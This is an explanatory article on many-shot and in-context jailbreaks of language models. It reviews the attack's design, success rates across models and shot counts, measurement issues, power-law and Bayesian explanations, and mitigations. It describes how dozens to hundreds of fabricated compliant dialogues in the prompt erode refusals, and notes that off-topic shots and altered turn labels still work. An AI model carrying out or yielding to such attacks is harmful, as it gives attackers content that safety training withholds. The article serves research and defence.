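# Many-Shot and In-Context Jailbreak Attacks and Model Capability

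## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a large language model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. In a many-shot jailbreak, an attacker fills the prompt with dozens to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attack relies on the model's ability to pick up a task from examples, which is also much of what makes language models useful. Researchers have therefore asked whether models become easier to jailbreak as they become more capable. The answer depends on what they measure and what they mean by "capable".

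### Safety training and refusal

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. They fine-tune it on dialogues that show the behavior they want and apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. Safety training is the part of this process that is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon.

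The word "jailbreak" spread through social media. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) traces it to posts from 2022, when people used it for what bloggers had just begun to call "prompt injection", and connects it with an older idea in computing, the exploit that gives a user privileges the system should withhold. The paper defines a jailbreak broadly, as any malicious input meant to make a model depart from its developers' intent, so a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translation service to produce Hindi has jailbroken it. Work on many-shot attacks mostly uses the word more narrowly, to mean getting past a refusal.

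### From a few shots to hundreds

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "dog: chien", and ends with "house:". A language model will complete the last line with "maison". The three examples define the task, without any instruction to translate or mention of French. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, the numerical settings produced by training, so nothing learned this way carries over to the next conversation. In general, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) followed by a new input, and the model predicts the output that fits. Each pair is called a shot. A prompt without examples is "zero-shot", and one with a handful is "few-shot".

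An in-context jailbreak has the same form, with harmful requests in place of the English words and compliant answers in place of the French ones. Two papers introduced it in 2023. In May, Rao and colleagues listed "few-shot hacking" in their taxonomy of jailbreaks, though their example was milder: a few sentences with the wrong sentiment labels, which mislead the model about what the task is. In October, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the method to get past refusals and named it the In-Context Attack. The shots need not concern the same subject as the final request, but like it, they contain requests that a safe assistant would refuse. The model picks up a general readiness to comply from them.

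Wei and colleagues randomly drew 20 requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and paired them with harmful answers from the open model Vicuna. They used up to 20 of these pairs as shots against four models, repeated the procedure three times, and averaged the results. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer, as reported in a 2024 revision of the paper.

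| Shots | Vicuna (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | QWen (7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The dashes mark prompts that did not fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. The three smaller models had windows of 4,096 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words, so 4,096 tokens is around 3,000 words. Vicuna and QWen could fit up to 15 shots. Llama-2 could fit only 10, because its standard system message (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) is very long. In 2023, then, the context window limited the attack, at least on small open models, and the rates in the table were still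 rising at that limit.

The ceiling soon lifted. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the 2024 study that took the attack to hundreds of shots, describe windows growing from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over the course of 2023. Leading commercial models in late 2026 typically offer about a million:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up 922,000.
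- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives 1 million for that model, which came out in September 2026.
- For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, gives 1,048,576, a total that input, reasoning and output share.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may have smaller context windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page lists up to 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 family. The limit can also vary by product. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in chat, half the limit for developers who use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface.

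Fifteen shots in 4,096 tokens is about 270 tokens per shot. By that rough estimate, a million-token window can hold more than 3,500 shots.

### Two measures of success

The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Of the two common measures, it is more intuitive and closer to what matters in practice. It depends on a judge, a person or program that decides which answers are harmful. The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success when it finds none. It can count a harmless answer as a success because the answer contains no stock phrase, and it can miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology. Wei and colleagues considered string matching unreliable, so they added a second judge, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful answers, and had people decide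 the cases where the two disagreed.

The choice of requests matters as much. With no attack, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 1% of requests on AdvBench and 19% on HarmBench, a newer benchmark that also includes requests for copyrighted text. One shot left Llama-2's rate at 0% on AdvBench but raised it from 3% to 19% on HarmBench. A success rate therefore means little without its benchmark and judge, and rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

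Another weakness of the success rate is that measuring it with a few shots can give almost no indication of what it will be with a few more. In the GPT-4 column, the rate was 0% with no shots, 0% with one, 1% with five and 46% with ten. Anyone who had stopped at five would have concluded that the attack did not work on GPT-4.

The second measure, negative log-likelihood, can pick up movement in that flat stretch. Instead of letting the model answer and judging the result, the experimenter takes a harmful answer written in advance and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it. Anil and colleagues define the quantity as

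NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

Here q₁ to qₙ are the requests in the shots, and a₁ to aₙ are the compliant answers to them. q\* is the final request, and a\* is the prepared harmful answer. P is the model's probability for that answer given everything before it, and E is the average over many draws of shots and final requests. A lower value means the harmful answer is more probable. In most experiments, Anil and colleagues drew the final request from the same pool as the shots.

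Suppose that extra shots raise the probability of a short harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A tester who samples a hundred answers before and after will almost certainly record 0% harmful answers both times. The negative log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, falls from 13.8 to 9.2. It can reveal this change because safety training makes harmful answers rare but not impossible. Wei and colleagues consider a probability of exactly zero unrealistic, given the complexity of language and the toxic text in the training data.

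Negative log-likelihood also has drawbacks. It scores one particular wording, but a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so a model might comply often and still assign the prepared text a low probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers have a high negative log-likelihood however willing the model is to give them. The measure works best when the model and the prepared answers stay fixed and only the number of shots changes. Comparisons between models need more care and are sometimes impossible. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison because those models did not provide the necessary probabilities. The success rate is also needed to tell when, or whether, real users would start to see harmful answers, because a falling curve does not show this.

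### What "more effective on capable models" can mean

The claim that an attack works better on capable models may mean that it needs fewer shots, that it succeeds more often for the same effort, or that the answer it obtains is more useful to the attacker. One of these can be true without the others, even within one small experiment.

GPT-4 was easily the most capable model in Wei and colleagues' main comparison. With the attacker's effort fixed at five shots, it looked the most resistant of the four models, with an attack success rate of 1% against 12% to 45% for the others. At 15 shots, the rate was 79% for GPT-4 and 55% for QWen. Counting the shots needed to reach a given success rate is also ambiguous, because the ranking depends on the rate chosen. QWen passed 40% at five shots and GPT-4 only at ten, but GPT-4 went on to pass 60% and QWen never did within its window. Anyone claiming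 that one model is more vulnerable than another therefore has to specify the number of shots or the success rate at which the claim holds. In other experiments, "effort" may mean the number of attempts or the attacker's time.

Neither measure fully captures whether a jailbreak's output is useful to the attacker. Rao and colleagues distinguish an attack that fails from one that makes the system depart from its developers' intent without giving the attacker the intended result. For example, an attempt to extract a system's hidden instructions might leave it producing no output. Similarly, in their translation example, the hijacked service produces Hindi, but the Hindi may be wrong. A model that knows little chemistry can also comply with a dangerous chemistry request and give a worthless answer, which a judge looking for compliance may well count as a success. Greater capability could therefore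 make jailbreaks more dangerous even if the success rate stayed the same or fell.

A model's capability is its general skill, which researchers estimate from benchmarks. It is distinct from the model's release date and from its size, which is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Size and capability tend to rise together among models that one developer has trained in the same way, but much less dependably across developers and years. Gemma 4 31B is newer than Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, but has fewer than half as many parameters and a context window about 60 times as long. Later models have usually also had different safety training, sometimes with known attacks in mind, so comparing old models with new ones mixes the effect of capability with the effect of several years' work on defences.

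Model size alone explains little of the variation in the table. Vicuna, Llama-2 and QWen all have about 7 billion parameters, but five-shot attacks on them succeeded 45%, 12% and 43% of the time, respectively. Vicuna may have been at a disadvantage because it had generated the harmful answers used in the shots. Comparing models from one family is a fairer test of size. On HarmBench, with as many shots as would fit, Wei and colleagues recorded success rates of 62% for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 65% for the 13-billion-parameter version, a difference too small to show whether size matters.

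## How success grows with the number of examples in the prompt

In the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, the small open models could fit only 10 to 15 shots in their context windows, and success rates were still rising at that limit. Anil and colleagues measured success rates up to 256 shots. They attacked models from 2023 that developers have since replaced, so their success rates don't describe current models. Researchers still use their method and test their conclusions.

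### The original experiments

The main target was Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Some tests also covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. To get enough shots, the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but had no safety training. They shuffled the resulting question-and-answer pairs and formatted them as an earlier conversation.

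Of their three test sets, the malicious-use set comes closest to real misuse. It holds about 10,000 questions that the helpful-only model wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, in areas such as deception and discrimination. The personality set asks yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and an answer counts as harmful if it fits the trait. The insult set has 568 innocent questions, on topics such as cooking and Cantonese opera, paired with abusive answers in the shots, so success there means only that the model is rude to the user.

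Claude 2.0 also served as the judge. The researchers gave it about a dozen hand-labelled examples and had it sort answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled test cases. The table shows how often the attack got harmful answers from Claude 2.0 on the malicious-use set.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
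|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarize this by saying that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is an overstatement if it means nearly every time, since the rates at 205 shots were between 39% and 73%. The researchers saw no plateau, even with prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. At the last step, the rate rose by 10 percentage points or more in three of the four categories, but by only 3 for discrimination.

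The other two sets were easier for the attacker. On the insult set, Claude 2.0 was rude more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256, so the attack's failure at 5 shots applies only to the malicious-use set. On the personality set, about 128 shots brought all the models close to a 100% rate of harmful answers, although Llama 2's small context window limited how many shots it could take. A model needs no dangerous knowledge to answer "yes" to a question about its own ruthlessness, so a rate near 100% on this set is weak evidence of how often the same model would explain how to commit a crime.

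A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, leaving out the copyright ones. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the requests. HarmBench had already tested this model with several black-box attacks, which need only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. The best of these was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, at 2%. Jailbreaks written by people had reached 0%.

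GPT-4 judged the answers for the many-shot attack, while a fine-tuned Llama 2 judged those for the older attacks. On a large sample of answers, GPT-4 agreed with HarmBench's labels 91% of the time. In most of the disagreements, HarmBench had labelled the answer harmful, so the change of judge probably did not inflate the 31% success rate. Combining the many-shot attack with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

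### The power law

On the malicious-use set, the success rate barely moves for the first eight shots. The negative log-likelihood falls over that stretch too, and Anil and colleagues found that it followed the same kind of formula on all three sets:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the negative log-likelihood after one shot, so a model that assigns harmful answers a very low probability has a large C. The exponent α determines how fast the negative log-likelihood falls as shots are added. K is a floor that the negative log-likelihood approaches but never reaches, so if K is above zero, the harmful answer never becomes certain.

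When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α and intercept log C. If K is positive, the line becomes a curve that flattens as n grows.

As an invented case, take K = 0, C = 2 and α = 0.5. Raising n to the power −0.5 is the same as dividing by its square root, so the negative log-likelihood is 2 divided by the square root of the number of shots:

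| Shots | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 1 | 37% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 78% |

Reaching 0.25 takes 64 shots. Each halving takes four times as many shots as the one before, so the first halving costs the attacker 3 extra shots and the third costs 48. (The probabilities are e^(−NLL). When the NLL is an average over many requests, they are geometric means.)

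Solving the formula for n gives the number of shots needed to reach any target:

n = (C / (target − K))^(1/α)

If C doubles to 4, the attacker needs 256 shots instead of 64. If C stays at 2 and α is halved to 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096. If K is 0.25, no number of shots is enough. Raising C multiplies the number of shots needed by a fixed factor, so a larger context window can make up for it. Lowering α multiplies the number by a factor that grows as the attacker's target becomes more ambitious. Anil and colleagues therefore judged defences mainly by whether they changed the exponent α.

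The law does not predict success rates directly, partly because the negative log-likelihood depends heavily on the length of the prepared answer. This value fell far below 1 on the personality set, where an answer is about one token long. It was in the hundreds on the malicious-use set, where the answers are paragraphs, yet Claude 2.0 gave some harmful answer to more than half of the deception requests at 128 shots.

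The formula is also only approximate. With zero shots, n^(−α) is infinite, but a real model's negative log-likelihood is finite. On an older family of Anthropic models, the researchers got a closer fit from a "bounded" version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which also levels off when n is small. The constant n_c marks roughly where the steady decline begins. The researchers acknowledge that this version may fit better only because it has an extra constant. The plain power law is best treated as a good description of the range they measured, which ends at a few hundred shots.

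### Changing the format or the topic

The attack also works without the standard labels for user and assistant turns, so a developer who watched for those labels would not reliably block it. Anil and colleagues tested this on the insult set by swapping the labels, translating them or replacing them with other words. These changes shifted the intercept substantially but hardly affected the exponent. The altered formats seemed to work better than the standard one, possibly because they looked less like the dialogues used in safety training. When the researchers used unrelated words as labels, the model learned the new format from the prompt, and its internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the real labels over the first few shots.

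Changing the topic matters more. Someone who wants dangerous knowledge cannot write shots that contain it, so the attack would be much less useful if the shots had to match the final request. When the final request was about deception, shots from only the discrimination category failed, but shots from every category except deception worked about as well as shots that included it. For requests in most other categories, leaving out the target topic lowered the success rate, but the rate still rose with the number of shots. The researchers concluded that the shots must be diverse but need not be on topic, and suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might work for almost any request.

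Unlike the earlier study, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for mixed-topic prompts over single-topic ones on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. Kim, Lee and colleagues suspect the results differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while the earlier team had a model write new ones. If the attack depends on harmful examples that the model has not seen before, it is harder to prepare than it looks. Neither study varied the novelty and diversity of the examples separately, so the disagreement is unresolved.

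### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of law

Anil and colleagues prompted the base model from which Anthropic built Claude 2.0 with shots from six ordinary question sets, including logic problems, trivia and common-sense reasoning. As the number of shots grew, the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer also fell along power laws.

This resemblance fits the idea that a many-shot attack is just in-context learning from harmful examples, but it is only modest evidence because different processes can produce curves of the same shape. The idea might also explain why the attack was often more effective on larger models within one family, since these tend to be better at learning from examples. If the idea is right, it could be difficult to weaken the attack without also weakening the model's ability to learn from useful examples.

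### How far the results can be trusted

Anil and colleagues give no error bars. They argue that the same trend across many datasets is worth more than a precise figure for one. Every percentage in the malicious-use results is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each figure is based on 256 requests. A rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about six points either way. The rise from almost nothing at 8 shots to 39% or more at 205 far exceeds that margin, but the final 3-point rise for discrimination is well within it.

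The true margin is probably wider, because the researchers cut their prompts from overlapping stretches of one shuffled list, and an unusually effective run of shots could affect many of the measurements at once. They overlapped the prompts to make different shot counts easier to compare. Using Claude 2.0 to judge its own answers is another weakness, although the check against human labels makes a large error unlikely.

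Outsiders cannot rerun most of the work because the code, much of the data and several of the models are private. The HarmBench test is the main partial exception, because its requests and the source of its shots were public.

The basic version of the attack also requires access to a developer programming interface, because it inserts turns that the assistant never wrote, which consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not allow. The rates therefore describe what people with programming access could do in 2023, a much smaller group than all chatbot users.

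### Later models

Anil and colleagues briefed other developers before publishing in April 2024, by which time Anthropic had put some mitigations in place. Three months later, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a targeted mitigation that the company said effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks. Two studies from 2026 found that many-shot attacks still worked on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from the same family.

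One of them, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), tested the attack on three open models from 2024. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless answer, to 1, for full and specific help with the harmful request, so the scores are not success rates. The table gives the average score over 400 HarmBench requests, counting only the most harmful of three attempts at each. The standard errors are all below 0.02.

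| Shots | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

More shots still helped, but the shape of the curve depended on the model. Llama's score rose steeply up to 64 shots and then leveled off, with the differences among its last three values within the noise. The Qwen models reacted to the first shot, but their scores then changed little up to 32 shots and were still rising at 256. This test used code from a strengthened version of the attack, so a plain many-shot prompt might do somewhat worse.

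The researchers decided against using Llama Guard 3, a model that flags harmful content, as well as the unreliable search for refusal phrases. Llama Guard 3 cannot distinguish a new answer from text that the tested model copied from the prompt, and a many-shot prompt contains a lot of harmful text. This problem was most serious for models that the researchers had deliberately damaged by removing weights. The table omits those models.

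Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. On HarmBench, with no added defence, they recorded success rates of 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main table lists all four as 32-shot results, but elsewhere they write that Llama reached 63.5% at 64 shots and that Qwen rose from 22% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The figures for these two small models are therefore probably their peaks. In a longer test, the rates at 256 shots were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

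In both 2026 studies, success levels off at around 64 shots on Llama-3.1-8B but is still rising at 256 on Qwen models. Kim and colleagues had already found that, with some standing instructions at the top of the prompt, success peaked early, fell as they added shots and recovered only near the 128,000-token limit. Adding examples therefore does not reliably raise the success rate on every model. This does not disprove the power law, which describes negative log-likelihood rather than success rates.

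The low rates for GPT-4o and Gemini may reflect filtering of inputs and outputs by the companies that offer them, so the rates alone don't show that capable models resist the attack. Kim and colleagues left most models offered through an interface out of their study because of possible filtering. A model that resists many-shot prompts may also still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a method that escalates gradually over several turns of conversation succeeded against GPT-4o on 46% of HarmBench requests and 100% of AdvBench requests, while the many-shot attack succeeded on about 10% of each.

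There is less evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, mostly trying to make them give wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The attacks generally succeeded less often as the models spent longer reasoning.

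*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form had a 0% success rate on OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.4, though the same content often worked in a different form. A handful of examples also failed to make Claude 2.0 comply with malicious requests, but 64 or more worked. None of these studies tested hundreds of examples on a frontier model released in 2026.

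## Why examples in the prompt can override safety training

Any explanation of many-shot attacks has to account for two measured trends. The success rate stays near zero for the first several shots and then climbs, while the negative log-likelihood falls roughly as a power law in the number of shots, with an exponent that differs between models.

### Averaging over the examples

Anil and colleagues propose a toy version of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Its central part is an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head divides its attention among those tokens in shares that add up to 1. The toy model handles a many-shot prompt in three steps:

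1. Early layers gather the information in each shot onto the shot's last token.
2. In a middle layer, one head gives every shot an equal share of attention and writes the average to a token in the final question.
3. The remaining layers combine this average with the question and produce an answer. They receive nothing else from the shots.

Let vᵢ be the vector (a list of numbers) that the head would write if it attended only to shot i. With n shots, it writes

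hₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

The shots are random draws, so hₙ scatters around v, the average over all possible shots. The scatter shrinks as n grows, just as a poll becomes more precise with more respondents. If Σ is the covariance of the vectors for single shots, the covariance of hₙ is Σ/n.

Now let x stand for the final question and f(x + hₙ) for the probability that the attack succeeds. When n is large, hₙ is close to v, and a Taylor expansion gives

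f(x + hₙ) ≈ f(x + v) + D·(hₙ − v) + ½(hₙ − v)ᵀH(hₙ − v)

where D is the slope of f at x + v and H is its curvature. Averaging over many random prompts removes the slope term, because deviations in opposite directions cancel. The curvature term depends on squared deviations, which do not cancel, so it leaves a remainder proportional to the variance:

E[f(x + hₙ)] ≈ f(x + v) + tr(HΣ) / 2n

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (Anil and colleagues omit the 2, which does not affect the exponent.) The gap between the expected success rate and its limit therefore shrinks as 1/n, so doubling the number of shots halves it. The negative log-likelihood behaves the same way if the limiting probability is above zero.

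Anil and colleagues point out another possible source of 1/n. A real attention head also gives some attention to the special token that opens the prompt. As shots fill the prompt, this token's share of the attention shrinks roughly as 1/n, and its influence on the answer shrinks with it.

Either way, the exponent is 1. A larger model could have a different limit or a different constant in front of 1/n, but the 1/n comes from averaging, which works the same way for models of every size. The toy model therefore cannot explain why Anil and colleagues measured larger exponents for larger models.

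The theoretical model also fits the success rates poorly. On deception requests, Claude 2.0's rate rose from 1.2% at 8 shots to 5.9% at 16. If doubling the number of shots had halved the gap between the rate and its limit, the limit would be 10.6%, but the rate reached 72.7% at 205 shots. The derivation may hold only for large n, and 16 may be too few, but then the model leaves out the range in which the attack goes from useless to effective. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to future work. The derivation does show that a power law can arise from ordinary learning from examples, with nothing specific to harmful content.

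### Inferring who is speaking

The text that language models learn from has many kinds of authors, and a model predicts the next word better if it can tell which kind it is reading. On the Bayesian account, a many-shot prompt works as evidence about who is answering. Suppose there are only two possible speakers, a cautious one who refuses harmful requests and a compliant one who answers them. Safety training makes the compliant speaker very improbable at the outset. Bayes' rule then gives

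P(compliant | shots) / P(cautious | shots) = P(compliant) / P(cautious) × P(shots | compliant) / P(shots | cautious)

If each shot is r times as probable from the compliant speaker as from the cautious one, and the shots are independent once the speaker is fixed, the last ratio is r multiplied by itself n times:

posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ

This invented example uses r = 2 and prior odds of one to a million. The last column shows the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, assuming the compliant speaker always gives one and the cautious speaker never does.

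| Shots | Odds (compliant : cautious) | Probability of compliant speaker | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| 10 | 1 : 977 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 15 | 1 : 31 | 3.2% | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1.05 : 1 | 51% | 0.67 |
| 25 | 34 : 1 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 30 | 1,074 : 1 | 99.9% | 0.0009 |

Reaching even odds takes about 20 shots. If safety training made the compliant speaker another million times rarer, with prior odds of one to a trillion, it would take about 40. The number of shots needed is log(1/prior odds) / log r, so even a huge reduction in the prior adds only a modest number of shots.

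This account explains why the success rate stays flat at first and then rises steeply. It also explains why shots on other topics can work, since they still reveal what sort of speaker is answering. An experiment on a related effect, "in-context emergent misalignment", supports the account. In this effect, harmful answers about one narrow subject lead a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful text alone was not sufficient, and that the misbehavior increased when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behavior to continue rather than as evidence to consult. We would expect this if the model is inferring a speaker, because reference material reveals little about the person answering. The size of the effect varied with the model and the content.

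Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already turned the idea into a theorem. They write the model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with weight w, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − w. They assume that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after any prompt. They also assume that each sentence it produces shifts the log odds in its favor by more than β on average. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of

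(1/β) · (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model within ε of the ill-behaved component's level of behavior, or below it. The quantity β plays the role of log r. However small w is, a long enough prompt can elicit the behavior, unless training has reduced w to exactly zero.

Another theorem covers real conversations, where the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them. A many-shot prompt doesn't need this extra text because the attacker also writes the assistant's turns.

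The theory's weak point is its assumption that a model is a mixture of two distinct parts. Any probability distribution can be split in two mathematically, but nothing guarantees that a real model's parts stay as distinct as the theorem requires, and there is no natural way to extract them. To test the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part. Text sampled from the copy made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, close to their estimate.

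Across the behaviors examined, estimates of log(1/w) ranged from 18 to 30, and estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20. The first range corresponds to a prior between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even at the lowest β, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of shots before it answered many malicious requests, so the estimates for a disagreeable personality do not apply to such requests.

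Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. They conjecture that safety training may make the bad component rarer but also easier to recognize, so that each example has more effect.

### Why constant evidence does not produce a power law

In the invented case, the negative log-likelihood at first falls by about 0.69 with each shot. Once the compliant speaker is much more probable than the alternative, each extra shot halves it. Under a power law with no floor, each halving takes more shots than the one before. On logarithmic axes, the Bayesian curve bends downward more and more steeply, while the measured curves are close to straight lines.

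The success rates do not fit a constant r either. Claude 2.0's odds of giving a harmful answer to a deception request rose about fivefold between 8 and 16 shots, which corresponds to r ≈ 1.23. They rose by a similar factor between 64 and 205 shots, so r was only about 1.01 over that range. The first estimate is rough because the count at 8 shots is small, but the gap between the two is large.

Later shots may carry less evidence because they resemble earlier ones. The hundredth example of a compliant assistant adds little evidence beyond the first fifty. Alternatively, each shot might add the same evidence for a given request (a constant r), while the prior varies between requests. The model would then comply with some requests after a few shots and others only after many, so the average would rise slowly. Published averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

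Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build the declining value of evidence into the formula:

log odds = b + γ·n^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. If α is 0, every shot counts equally and γ is log r. If α is between 0 and 1, later shots count for less, so lowering the prior helps a defender more. With α = 0.5, lowering the prior from one in a million to one in a trillion quadruples the number of shots needed for even odds, instead of doubling it.

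They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 shots from five yes-or-no personality sets. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward or away from a trait. Steering toward the trait moved the whole learning curve to the left, so fewer shots were enough, and steering away moved it to the right, as a change in the prior should. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and its predictions of the number of shots needed to reach even odds correlated at 0.97 with the observed values. Under very strong steering the pattern broke down, and the answers drifted toward an even split between yes and no.

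The close fit is weaker support for the Bayesian account than it looks, because Bigelow and colleagues took the discount on later shots from power laws that others had observed, rather than deriving it from anything in the model. The formula also doesn't yield an exact power law. Once the compliant speaker is the more probable one, the negative log-likelihood falls roughly as e^(−γ·n^(1−α)), which is eventually faster than any power of n. Over a limited range of shots, the two curves can be hard to tell apart.

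Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the rival formulas directly. Theirs gives the probability of the next example as

p = (P₊^(kn+1)·ρ₊ + P₋^(kn+1)·ρ₋) / (P₊^(kn)·ρ₊ + P₋^(kn)·ρ₋)

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the matching and non-matching speakers, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each. The constant k measures how much the model learns from each example, so r equals (P₊/P₋)^k.

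In one comparison, they trained small models from scratch on artificial text, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on a curve, and predicted the rest. In another, they fitted the formulas to whole curves from seven Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning, personality and jailbreak tests. The table gives the average errors as a share of the mean probability, and lower is better.

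| Formula | Small models, predicted | Real models, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula predicted best on the small models. On the real ones, most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Their error measure also makes the formulas hard to tell apart. It uses raw probabilities, so it barely changes when a probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, even though the negative log-likelihood falls to a tenth of its value. The formulas disagree most in this region. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law for negative log-likelihood on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that the Bayesian formula had fitted well.

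Arora and colleagues also compared this model with its base version, which had no assistant training. The fitted prior for unsafe behavior was lower in the assistant version, but enough shots still raised the compliant speaker's probability to its maximum. They conclude that assistant training changed how readily the behavior appears but left the model's knowledge of it intact. This conclusion assumes that the Bayesian formula is the right way to interpret the curves. It also may not hold for every kind of training, since one method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers changed more than the priors in their small models.

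### What changes inside the model

Interpretability researchers look for the mechanism directly by recording a model's internal activations and altering them to see what happens. Most of this work uses harmless tasks, small models and at most a few dozen examples, so it applies to many-shot attacks only if those attacks rely on the same mechanism.

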